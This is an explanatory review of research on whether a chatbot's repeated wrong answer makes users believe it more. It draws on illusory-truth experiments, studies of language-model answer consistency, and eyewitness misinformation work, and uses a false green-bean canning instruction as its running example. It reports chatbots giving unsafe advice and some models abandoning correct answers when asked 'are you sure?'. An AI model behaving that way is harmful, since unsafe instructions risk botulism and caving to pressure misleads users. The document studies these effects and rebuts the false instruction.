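# Does a chatbot's repetition of a wrong answer make users believe it more?

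## What does it mean for a chatbot to repeat a wrong answer?

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Chatbots built on large language models often give the same wrong answer each time someone asks. This raises the question of whether a user who gets a false answer from a chatbot several times becomes surer of it than a user who gets it once. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and people who study how the public uses software have each studied parts of this question, but "repeat" refers to several different events in their work.

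Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot how to preserve green beans in jars. The chatbot replies that a boiling-water bath is safe, and says to fill the jars, close them and boil them in a deep pot. This is a false instruction, meaning a wrong direction about what to do. The National Center for Home Food Preservation, in *Putting A Lid On Green Beans*, supports only pressure canning for green beans. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in *Home-Canned Foods*, recommends only pressure canning for any low-acid food.

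The reason is botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness. Spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* can survive boiling water, and in a sealed jar with little oxygen and little acid they germinate and produce a toxin. Boiling-water canning is safe only for food with a pH of 4.6 or below, and green beans have a pH of 5.7 to 6.2. Water boils at 212 °F at sea level. Killing the spores at that temperature would take 7 to 11 hours, according to Weisskirch's *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* (2026). A pressure canner heats the jars to between 240 and 250 °F, according to the Clemson Home & Garden Information Center's *Pressure Canning*. Under-processed green beans caused two botulism outbreaks in the United States, in 2008 and 2009. The gardener is invented, but Oklahoma State University Extension's *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* advises home canners to use tested recipes instead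 of AI-generated ones.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software picks one. Training improves these predictions but, as Saadat and Nemzer (2026) explain in *Certainty robustness*, does not check facts, so a false answer can be as fluent as a true one.

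The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities (or to an adjusted version of them). This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Researchers often switch the randomness off and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same question then gets nearly the same text every time. If the gardener's chatbot samples and gives the boiling-water answer in 90% of new conversations, the chance that five new conversations all give it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Those five answers would be draws from one distribution, so their agreement would not mean that anyone had checked the answer five times.

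If a chatbot's earlier answer is still in the conversation, it can affect the next one, because the software includes the conversation so far in the model's input at each turn. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) represents the difference with two distributions. Given only a question *x*, a model with weights θ draws its answer from π_θ(· | *x*). With earlier conversation *c* also in the input, the model draws from π_θ(· | *x*, *c*), which can be a very different distribution.

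*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model's final answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then asked for a final answer with the model's first answer either visible or hidden. Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model. Averaged over all the prompts, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Visibility alone raised the probability the model assigned to its first answer by 0.21. Simple copying does not explain this, because when the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted the wrong number as the model's earlier answer, the model dropped it in 74.5% of cases. Seeing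 an earlier answer therefore makes a model more likely to repeat it, but the model can still override it when the question is easy.

A chatbot seems more likely to repeat a wrong answer the more often that answer has already appeared in the conversation. When Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong option as the assistant's own earlier reply, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10–42% after one planted reply and by 24–62% after five. Answers also became less varied. For Gemma 2 9B, the entropy of the answers (a measure of their spread, with a maximum of 2 here) fell from 0.86 with no earlier answer in view to 0.46 after two planted replies and to zero after ten, when the model chose the same option in all fifty attempts at a question. The planted options were random wrong choices, so these figures measure the effect of repeated text, not how often chatbots repeat their own mistakes.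 Still, they suggest that when a chatbot gives the same answer a fifth time, it does so in good part because the previous four are in the conversation.

### Five situations that look alike

Restatement is the simplest case. Later in the same conversation, the gardener asks how long to boil the jars, or asks for a summary, and the reply includes the claim that the bath is safe. The earlier answer is still in the chatbot's context, and the gardener has not asked the chatbot to reconsider it. An answer in this position can be hard to correct even with good information. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, took multiple-choice questions that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered correctly only some of the time, and added a one-line note naming the right option. The note corrected 80% of wrong first answers when the earlier answer was not in the context, but 23% when the model's own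 reasoning and answer were replayed above the note.

The gardener may instead ask "are you sure?" and get the same answer back. The first answer is still in the conversation, so the reply is another restatement, but it probably feels like a check to the gardener. Saadat and Nemzer asked four models that question after each of 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 of its 69 wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro 7 of 31, GPT-5.2 6 of 67 and Llama 4 Scout 12 of 127. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, but the study scored answers only as right or wrong, so some may have changed to different wrong answers. GPT-5.2 also abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 41.4% to 36.4% over nine further turns of "Are you sure?"

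A re-ask is the same question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no access to its earlier answer. (Some chatbots have a memory feature that carries text between conversations, so a new one is not entirely fresh.) Programmers sometimes start a new conversation when a chatbot keeps proposing the same failed fix, and sometimes it works. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested re-asking on 81 trivia errors by the small model Qwen2.5-7B, all of which remained after one request to answer again. Further requests in the same conversation corrected two of the 81 by the fifth turn, and a fresh conversation corrected none. Tran used greedy decoding, which makes a fresh conversation almost guaranteed to reproduce the first answer. A commercial chatbot that samples is more likely to give a different one. Researchers call a wrong answer a self-consistent error when even repeated sampling produces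 it every time.

Finally, the gardener may see several answers that agree. These could be samples from one model, which is equivalent to asking it again several times, or answers from different companies' chatbots. Different models' errors overlap, so agreement between companies is not the independent confirmation it appears to be. On test questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong and guessing at random would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more agreement than that, up to 97% for one pair of closely related Llama models, and finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. In a test of fifteen models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of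 all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, on a small set of 46 hard science questions, models from two companies sometimes shared a wrong answer that each gave with high consistency across samples.

All of these differ from the case of a chatbot that is wrong about many different questions. Imagine that the gardener asks about beans, then frost, then compost, and gets a false answer each time. The chatbot is repeatedly wrong, but it makes each false claim only once. A study of this case can show whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that they did so only if someone told them which answers had been right. Without that information, a model that had always been wrong persuaded people just as well as one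 that had made no errors. This result doesn't show whether hearing the claim about the boiling-water bath twice makes the gardener believe it more than hearing it once.

### Belief, confidence, reliance and action

Repetition might affect the gardener in several ways, and experiments do not all measure the same one. Perceived truth is how true a statement seems, usually rated on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Confidence is how likely the gardener thinks it is that the answer is right, say 70%. The two are similar, but researchers can compare a stated probability with how often such answers turn out to be right, a match known as calibration. Reliance is adopting the chatbot's answer or acting on it, and overreliance is doing so when the answer is wrong. A gardener who copies the method onto a recipe card already relies on it, but acts on it only when putting the jars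 into the pot.

Users' actions don't always show how strongly they believe an answer. A cautious gardener who is 90% sure that a boiling-water bath is safe may still buy a pressure canner, because a 10% chance of botulism is too high. Another who is only 60% sure may boil the jars anyway, having nothing else in the kitchen. If repetition raised the cautious gardener's confidence from 80% to 90%, she would buy the canner either way, and an experiment that recorded only actions would miss the effect. Trust in the chatbot is different from both belief and action. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, participants with more trust were less likely to end up with the right answer, while those with more confidence were more likely to.

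Most quiz questions have an answer that someone can look up, and a mistake about them usually does little harm. A false instruction is different because people carry it out, and the result may come late or never. The CDC advises canning no more than a household will use in a year, so a jar can sit on a shelf for months. Botulinum toxin can't be seen, smelled or tasted. Symptoms begin between 6 hours and 2 weeks after the meal, according to the South Carolina DHEC's *Botulism (Clostridium botulinum toxin)*, and by then the gardener may have eaten many other foods.

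A gardener who follows the false instruction usually has no symptoms, and could easily take that as proof that the chatbot was right. The United States had a median of 19 laboratory-confirmed cases of foodborne botulism a year between 2001 and 2017. Weisskirch attributes the low number to good canning practice, and points out that people sometimes never trace an illness back to a jar. The National Center for Home Food Preservation hears the same reasoning as the gardener's from people who have boiled their beans for years and never fallen ill. Ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the conversation on whether an answer was right, is scarce here, and everyday experience tends to support the error.

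It is hard to guess whether this difference strengthens or weakens the effect of repetition. People may check an instruction more carefully than a piece of trivia because the stakes are higher, but once they have acted on it, they may have a reason to keep believing it.

### The ideal experiment

A direct test would give every participant the same false answer and vary only how often the chatbot restates it. The participants would know little about the subject and would all ask the same question. Researchers would randomly assign them to see zero, one, three or more restatements, and would record their confidence in the answer after the first reply and after each restatement. The effect of *k* restatements would be *C*ₖ − *C*₀, where *C*ₖ is average confidence after *k* restatements and *C*₀ is average confidence at the same point in the conversation among participants who saw none. Comparing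 *C*₁ − *C*₀ with *C*₃ − *C*₁ would show whether the first restatement raises confidence more than the next two combined.

An experiment on repetition would have to keep the chatbot's wording, detail and tone constant. Real chatbots seldom restate an answer word for word. They add a reason, a list of steps or an apology, and if users' confidence then rises, the addition may be the cause rather than the repetition. Conversations with fewer restatements would need neutral turns of the same length, perhaps about labelling the jars, so that all participants spend the same time with the chatbot. Repeatedly asking participants how confident they are may also affect their confidence, since people like to be consistent with a number they have already given. Some participants should therefore give only one rating, at the end.

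The results would be more useful if the study also included conversations in which the chatbot repeats the true answer. If repetition raised confidence in the true and false answers by the same amount, it would make people more confident but no better at telling true answers from false ones. The study could also record what participants then choose to do. For this part, the false instruction should be harmless, and participants should be given the correct answer before they leave.

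No published experiment appears to have varied how many times a chatbot repeats the same wrong answer and measured whether users believe it more. Psychologists have varied the number of repetitions, but mostly with statements that did not come from a chatbot. Studies that measure how consistently models err don't involve human readers. Studies of people using chatbots have tended to vary how many different questions the chatbot gets wrong, or how many answers appear side by side.

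## Why does a repeated statement seem truer?

Psychologists have measured the effect of repetition on belief since at least the 1970s. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. All the statements were plausible, but few college students would know whether they were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote a true one, that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent).

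The participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session and stayed flat for the others, whether the statements were true or false. The participants had received no evidence about any of the statements, so the repetition itself seems to have made the repeated ones more believable.

### The standard experiment

Most later studies have three stages, which Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) describe in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, a catalogue of 181 studies. First, participants read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia. They often do a small task that keeps them reading, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Then comes a delay, ranging from none to several months. Finally, participants rate the truth of a list of statements, typically half from the first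 stage and half new.

The illusory truth effect is the average rating of old statements minus the average rating of new ones. Researchers usually swap the lists between participants, so a statement that is old for one person is new for another. Otherwise, the old statements might get higher ratings just because they were more plausible to begin with. Some studies instead compare a person's first and second ratings of the same statement, as Hasher and colleagues did.

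The standard experiment corresponds to a chatbot that gives an answer and later restates it once. A participant rating a new statement is like a user reading the first answer, and one rating an old statement is like a user reading the restatement.

### How large the effect is

The most recent estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and got an average effect of *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here *g* is Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare studies with different rating scales:

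*d* = (*M*_repeated − *M*_new) / *SD*

*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4(*n* − 1) − 1))

*M* is an average rating, *SD* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* is the number of participants. The second line corrects for small samples, which overestimate *d*. With 50 participants, the correction lowers *d* by only about 1.5%.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 puts the average rating of repeated statements above about 64% of the ratings of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.65 points on a six-point scale, so a *g* of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point. That could tip someone who was undecided, but it would not convince someone who disbelieved the statement.

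The figure of 0.37 includes a correction for missing studies. Ye and colleagues drew a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true value, and small studies should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of it. Instead, most of the small studies found large, statistically significant effects, and few found no effect. The most likely reason is that small studies without a significant result often go unpublished, although small studies can also differ from large ones in other ways. Ye and colleagues used the relationship between effect size and precision to estimate what a very precise study would find, which lowered the average. They warn that this correction is less accurate when studies vary a lot, as these do.

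A second weakness, missing data, is harder to fix. Calculating *g* when the same person rates both old and new statements requires the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which none of the publications reported in their text. Ye and colleagues had to fill in this correlation for 282 of their 366 effects, and the standard deviation for 136. When they used the lowest and highest plausible values instead of the middle ones, the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. Henderson and colleagues, who produced the systematic map, had also planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because they thought that filling in so much missing data required assumptions that were too strong. There is little doubt that the effect exists, since it also appears in large preregistered experiments, but its average size is less certain than the narrow confidence interval implies.

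The average effect also differed by material. It was 0.41 for ordinary declarative statements and 0.17 for news headlines in a social media format, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. Repetition raised ratings by 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that repeats itself may therefore make users surer of its right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

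### More repetitions and longer delays

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which participants saw a statement more than once before the test, so their estimate can't show what a third or fourth repetition adds. Hassan and Barber tested this by showing participants trivia statements for four seconds at a time and asking them to rate how interesting each one was. During the session, which took about an hour, some statements appeared once and others many times, in random order. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones from 1 to 6. One experiment showed statements up to nine times and had 51 participants, and the other showed them up to 27 times and had 57.

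| Showings a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The largest gain came when participants saw a statement for the second time. In the first experiment, one earlier showing added 0.51 points, and two more added another 0.24 in total. These gains correspond to *C*₁ − *C*₀ and *C*₃ − *C*₁ in the ideal chatbot experiment. If a chatbot's restatements work the same way, the first would raise belief about twice as much as the next two together.

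Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fitted the truth ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, each doubling of encounters adds the same amount, so going from one encounter to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The measured ratings rose even more steeply at first. In the first experiment, the first gain was 0.51 points, whereas a logarithmic curve through the first and last points would give about 0.28. In the second experiment, there was no statistically significant increase beyond nine showings.

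These experiments provide limited evidence about chats. All the statements were true, because the researchers didn't want to leave participants with false beliefs. They relied on earlier findings that repetition affects unfamiliar true and false statements equally. The samples were small, and an hour of trivia is boring, which may have enlarged the effect. Participants also saw other statements between repetitions, while a chatbot may restate an answer in three replies in a row. Hassan and Barber expected spaced repetitions to have more effect than closely packed ones, and mention preliminary results from their laboratory that support this.

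*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) examined how long the effect lasts. The researchers asked British adults to sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then tested the same people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each test mixed 16 of the old statements with 16 new ones. Each old statement appeared in only one test, so participants had read it just once before rating it. Across the 567 people analysed, the average truth rating on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

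The gap between the truth ratings of repeated and new statements shrank from 0.68 points in the immediate test to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, but was statistically significant each time. It shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell from 4.80 to 4.28, while ratings of new statements barely changed. Over all four tests combined, 85% of participants gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones.

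Ye and colleagues did not find such a steady decline. In their data, the effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week, and most of the differences were not significant. But they were comparing studies that also differed in their tasks, materials and participants. *The Trajectory of Truth* held these constant, so it is better evidence about delay. Its effect was largest in the immediate test, which is close to the situation of a user who reads a restatement a few minutes after the original answer.

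### Processing fluency and referential theory

The most common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read or understand. People find a statement easier to understand the second time they read it, and they tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, usually without noticing where it came from. Hassan and Barber point to experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easier to read or the speaker was easier to understand, even though nothing had been repeated.

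Judging truth by ease is often sensible. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, cite an argument that people probably hear the one true version of a fact more often than any of the many possible false versions. If so, what feels familiar is more likely to be true. But in an experiment cited by Ye and colleagues, participants who were taught to associate ease with falsehood then judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Ease is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is true, since false answers can be just as fluent.

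Referential theory, which Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed in 2017, attributes the effect to links between ideas in memory. Riesthuis and Woods illustrate it with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most readers already connect "highway" with "road", but not with "longest" or "in the world". Reading the statement links these ideas, and reading it again strengthens the links. The statement then fits better with what is in memory, so the reader judges it truer. This theory is compatible with the explanation that repeated statements seem truer because they are easier to process, since a statement whose parts fit together is also easier to process.

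For a chatbot, the most useful difference between these explanations is what they predict about a paraphrase. Suppose the chatbot first tells the gardener that "a boiling-water bath is safe for green beans" and later that "you can safely process your beans in boiling water". The wording differs, so having read the first sentence makes the second less easy to perceive than an exact copy would be (perceptual fluency). But the meaning is the same, so the second sentence should still be easier to understand (conceptual fluency). The fluency account therefore predicts that a paraphrase will raise belief, though perhaps less than an exact copy if perceptual fluency contributes much.

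Wording plays no role in referential theory, so a paraphrase should have the same effect as an exact repetition if it connects the same ideas in the same way. A sentence that uses the same ideas but contradicts the original, such as "a boiling-water bath is unsafe for green beans", should not make the original seem truer. Ye and colleagues report that Jessica Udry and Sarah Barber tested something similar in 2023 and concluded that easy reading and familiar words were not enough to produce the effect, which requires repetitions with a consistent meaning.

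The meta-analysis found an effect of 0.36 for exact repetition and 0.63 for gist repetition, which expresses the same meaning in different words. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 16 of the 366 effects involved gist repetition, and their confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.91, so we can't conclude that paraphrases work better. But there is no sign here that rewording removes the effect, so a chatbot that varies its wording probably doesn't protect its users by doing so. Ye and colleagues consider the result compatible with both explanations.

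Knowing that one has just read a statement doesn't seem to be enough to cancel the effect of repetition. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, the effect was largest in the immediate test, when participants were most likely to recognise the old statements. Some researchers had expected recognition to weaken or remove the effect, because people might ignore the feeling of ease if they know its cause. A gardener who can scroll up through a chat and see the same advice three times knows why it feels familiar, but may still find it more believable.

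### Prior knowledge, implausible claims and existing attitudes

Researchers long assumed that repetition makes a statement seem truer only when people don't know whether it is true. On this view, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would reject the claim that the Atlantic is. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) describes two models that make the disagreement over this assumption precise. Let *k* be the probability that a person draws on correct knowledge, *f* the probability that fluency leads the person to answer "true", and *b* the probability of guessing "true" when neither applies.

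If knowledge comes first, the probability of calling a false statement true is (1 − *k*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*].

If fluency comes first, it is *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *k*) × *b*.

As an invented example, suppose that *k* is 0.9, *b* is 0.5, and repetition raises *f* from 0.1 to 0.3. Knowledge then protects people much better in the knowledge-first model, where the chance of accepting the false statement rises from 5.5% to 6.5%, than in the fluency-first model, where it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%.

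Lisa Fazio and colleagues compared the models in 2015, using false statements such as the one about the Atlantic. Lacassagne and colleagues report that the fluency-first model fitted the answers well and the other did not. Fazio's team had used a separate group of people to establish which facts were common knowledge, so the participants themselves may not have known them. But Riesthuis and Woods note that repetition raised belief in false statements even when participants gave the correct answer afterwards, so people can apparently have the right fact in memory and not use it.

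The effect is much harder to see with absurd claims. An earlier study found no effect for statements like "The Earth is a perfect square". Fazio and colleagues suggested in 2019 that repetition might raise perceived truth equally for all statements, but that true-or-false answers can't show the change when nearly everyone answers the same way. Suppose perceived truth follows a bell curve and repetition always shifts it by 0.37 standard deviations. If 50% of people called a statement true at first, repetition would raise that share to 64%. If only 2% did, the share would rise to about 5%, an increase that a small experiment could easily miss.

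Lacassagne and colleagues looked for this small shift with a more sensitive measure. They showed 232 people highly implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", five times each, and then asked for truth ratings from −50 to +50. New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. The difference was statistically significant, but participants still considered the repeated statements clearly false. Repeated statements were rated higher than new ones by 53% of participants, lower by 28%, and the same by 19%. Some people may distrust an absurd claim more because it is familiar.

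People's existing attitudes seem to protect them less from the effect of repetition than a claim's implausibility does. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with main analyses based on 47 and 110 Americans who accepted climate science. These participants read claims typical of climate scientists and of climate sceptics for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of other tasks, they rated the truth of old and new claims from 1 to 6. Reading sceptical claims once before raised their average rating from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second.

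In the second result, the average rose from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Among the 36 participants who were most alarmed about climate change, the average rating of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50, the midpoint. The effect also held for claims that participants themselves later identified as sceptical, so misunderstanding which side a claim supported cannot fully explain it.

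Jiang and colleagues conclude that repetition helped climate-sceptical claims about as much as claims in line with climate science. There is some room for doubt, because the claims in line with climate science gained more in both experiments (0.75 and 0.86 points, against 0.49 and 0.60 for the sceptical claims). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were also true, so believing them more was not always a mistake. Even so, people with a considered opinion became more receptive to claims against it after reading them once.

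A novice gardener knows far less that could contradict a claim about canning. "A boiling-water bath is safe for green beans" sounds reasonable because boiling kills most germs, and it is not common knowledge that spores survive it. The claim resembles the plausible, unfamiliar trivia that repetition is most effective at making seem true.

### What carries over to a chat

Chatbot users ask for the statements they read, whereas participants in trivia experiments mostly get facts they never wanted and sort them by topic. Someone who asks how to can beans will probably read the answer closely and consider at once whether to believe it. In studies that asked for a truth judgement at the first reading, Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. If a user's private judgement works like such a rating, repeating the answer a few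 minutes later may do little to make it more believable.

There are two reasons not to rely on this protection. It seems to fade after about two days, according to studies that Ye and colleagues cite. Hasher and colleagues' participants judged truth every time, and their ratings of repeated statements still rose over sessions two weeks apart. A small effect of repetition also doesn't mean that belief is low, since participants who have rated a statement once may try to give the same rating again. A gardener who accepted the false answer at the first reading could stay just as convinced for the same reason, whether or not the chatbot repeated it.

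The starting level of belief is different too. *The Trajectory of Truth* used statements that people rated near the middle of the scale, leaving plenty of room for ratings to move. Someone who consults a chatbot may already be inclined to believe the first answer. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a shift that takes a statement from 50% to 64% would take one from 90% to only 95%. An experiment with chatbot users might therefore find a small change in confidence even if repetition affected them exactly as it affects people in the laboratory.

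Laboratory participants also usually rate repeated and new statements side by side, so the familiar ones stand out. A user who asks only about beans has no such contrast. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 in studies where one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones, but that estimate comes from just five results, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61. This lack of evidence is a serious gap because the ideal chatbot experiment would also compare separate groups of people.

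This research applies even less directly to false instructions. Ye and colleagues sorted their materials into declarative statements, headlines, and claims such as opinions and advertising, with no category for advice about what to do. An instruction such as "Boil the jars" is not strictly true or false, but a person who follows it accepts the unstated claim that boiling is safe.

Experiments on opinions offer a partial comparison, since some of the opinions they use, such as "Competition in schools is not good for young children", are close to advice. Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 participants in total. When participants first sorted statements by topic, repetition made opinions seem truer, as it did with facts. When participants first classified each statement as a fact or an opinion, there was no evidence that repetition made the statements they had marked as opinions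 seem truer. For general opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", repeated statements even got lower ratings than new ones.

How a person first interprets a statement thus seems to affect how much truer it seems when repeated. A gardener who reads "boil the jars" as a fact about canning may be more open to the effect than one who reads it as a chatbot's suggestion. Participants in these experiments read trivia with no particular speaker to trust or doubt, whereas every restatement in a conversation comes from the same chatbot.

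## Does repetition still persuade when it all comes from one source?

If a neighbour tells a gardener three times that a boiling-water bath is safe for canning green beans, the second and third times add almost no evidence, because the neighbour has learned nothing in between. Three neighbours who had each checked independently would be better evidence. A chatbot that restates its answer is like the single neighbour, so users should give the repetition very little weight. In experiments with human speakers, people often give one speaker's repetition much more weight than that.

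### One person's opinion can seem widely shared

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on what people conclude when one member of a group keeps repeating an opinion. In the first, 177 students read comments about preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Some students read one comment in favour, by Jim. Others read three similar comments, either all by Jim or by Jim, Mark and John. All the students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners shared this view.

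The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments by Jim and 72% after comments by three people. The pattern was the same among the 137 of 177 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so Jim's view seemed more popular when he repeated it even to students who knew that the comments all came from him.

In the second experiment, 60 students imagined advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. On a seven-point scale, their likelihood of recommending this averaged 3.45 after they read one employee's comment in favour. It averaged 4.55 after three comments, whether one employee or three had made them. But each comment gave a different reason, so the students who read three comments had also read more arguments.

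The third experiment dealt with this problem by using exact copies. The students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, and half of them also saw two more copies further down the page, apparently added by the email software. The copies raised the students' estimate of support for the writer's view from 38% to 44%. The increase was just as clear among the 271 of 305 students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person.

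Four of the experiments asked for a percentage:

| Group whose opinion the students estimated | One comment | Three comments by one person | Three comments by three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey homeowners, first experiment | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Invented Belgian party, exact copies | 38% | 44% | – |
| New Jersey homeowners, fourth experiment | 60% | 67% | – |
| Invented Belgian party, reworded comments | 43% | 63% | – |
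| US Republican Party, reworded comments | 43% | 39% | – |

Weaver and colleagues report that estimates of support after one person's repeated comments were on average 90% as high as estimates after comments by three people. This ratio overstates the relative effect of repetition because it includes the support people would have inferred from a single comment. In the first experiment, repetition by one person raised estimates by 9 percentage points over a single comment, while two extra speakers raised them by 15, so repetition had about 60% of the effect of the extra speakers.

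Their explanation is that a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily, and people take this familiarity as a sign that many others hold it. In the fourth experiment, students who had read three comments by one person recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", faster than students who had read one comment. Students who recognised the words faster also tended to give higher estimates of support for the opinion. But recognition speed accounted for only a small part of the effect, since allowing for it reduced the standardised effect of repetition from 0.17 to 0.14.

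Repetition had no effect on estimates about the Republican Party, where the comments favoured a more moderate position on abortion. Most students already knew that this position was unpopular among Republicans, and they seem to have relied on that knowledge. In the last experiment, such knowledge prevented the effect only briefly. Princeton students considered a proposal to open professional schools there, which they knew was unpopular on campus. One student's repeated support for the proposal did not raise their estimates when they answered at once, but it raised them from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale when they first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article.

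Among the students who answered at once, comments by three different people had no effect either, so this result doesn't show that people discount a single source until they forget who was speaking. The students were apparently relying on what they knew about the campus, not on how many people had spoken. A novice gardener has no comparable knowledge of what experienced canners think about boiling beans.

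These experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether participants believed it. A gardener could conclude that many people boil their beans and still think the practice is unsafe. Weaver and colleagues also describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which one student's three arguments for comprehensive exams persuaded readers no more than a single argument. Apparent popularity may still affect belief indirectly, since people often assume that a view with many supporters has some merit. *Illusory Consensus Effect* (Sutton, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which repetition also raised estimates of how many people believed a piece of information or already knew it.

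### One eyewitness or three

Research on eyewitness memory is more relevant to belief, because the participants have to decide what happened. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation*, showed people a video of a crime and then gave them three eyewitness reports. False claims appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came from one witness or three. Repeated claims misled people more, whether they came from one witness or three.

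A second experiment by Foster and colleagues is more like the gardener's situation. People who had never seen the video read the same reports and rated their confidence that each claim about the crime was true. They could rely only on what they read, like a novice using a chatbot. They too were more confident in repeated claims, and the number of witnesses again made no difference.

O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, repeated the first of these experiments with new material. They had 267 students watch 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. Some details in the interviews were wrong, such as the name of the bank. In the final test, the students chose between the true detail and the false one, so guessing would be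 correct 50% of the time.

On details that the interviews got wrong, students were right 56% of the time if they had read the false version once and 46% of the time if they had read it three times. On details that the interviews left out, they were right 70% and 68% of the time, so repetition lowered accuracy mainly where the information was false. Students did no worse when three witnesses gave the false details (52% correct) than when one did (49%).

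The students may have overlooked the witness numbers on the cover pages, so O'Donnell and colleagues ran a second experiment with 268 people, using filmed interviews in which the three witnesses were visibly different women. Repetition lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, but accuracy was about the same with one witness (58%) as with three (57%). In another comparison, the unrepeated false details were spread over all three interviews, and accuracy fell only from 57% to 54% with repetition, a difference that could be due to chance.

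O'Donnell and colleagues combined 19 results from 12 studies and estimated the effect of repeating misinformation at *g* = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). They estimated the effect of the number of witnesses at −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15), using eight results, all from their own experiments and those of Foster and colleagues. A large advantage for three witnesses over one is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

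The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy when the interviews had left a detail out. In the first experiment, each extra point of confidence in those answers multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.6. When the interviews had given a false detail, each point multiplied the odds by only about 1.2, and even the most confident answers were right only about half the time. In the second experiment, confidence was again a weaker guide for false details, but the most confident answers were clearly better than chance.

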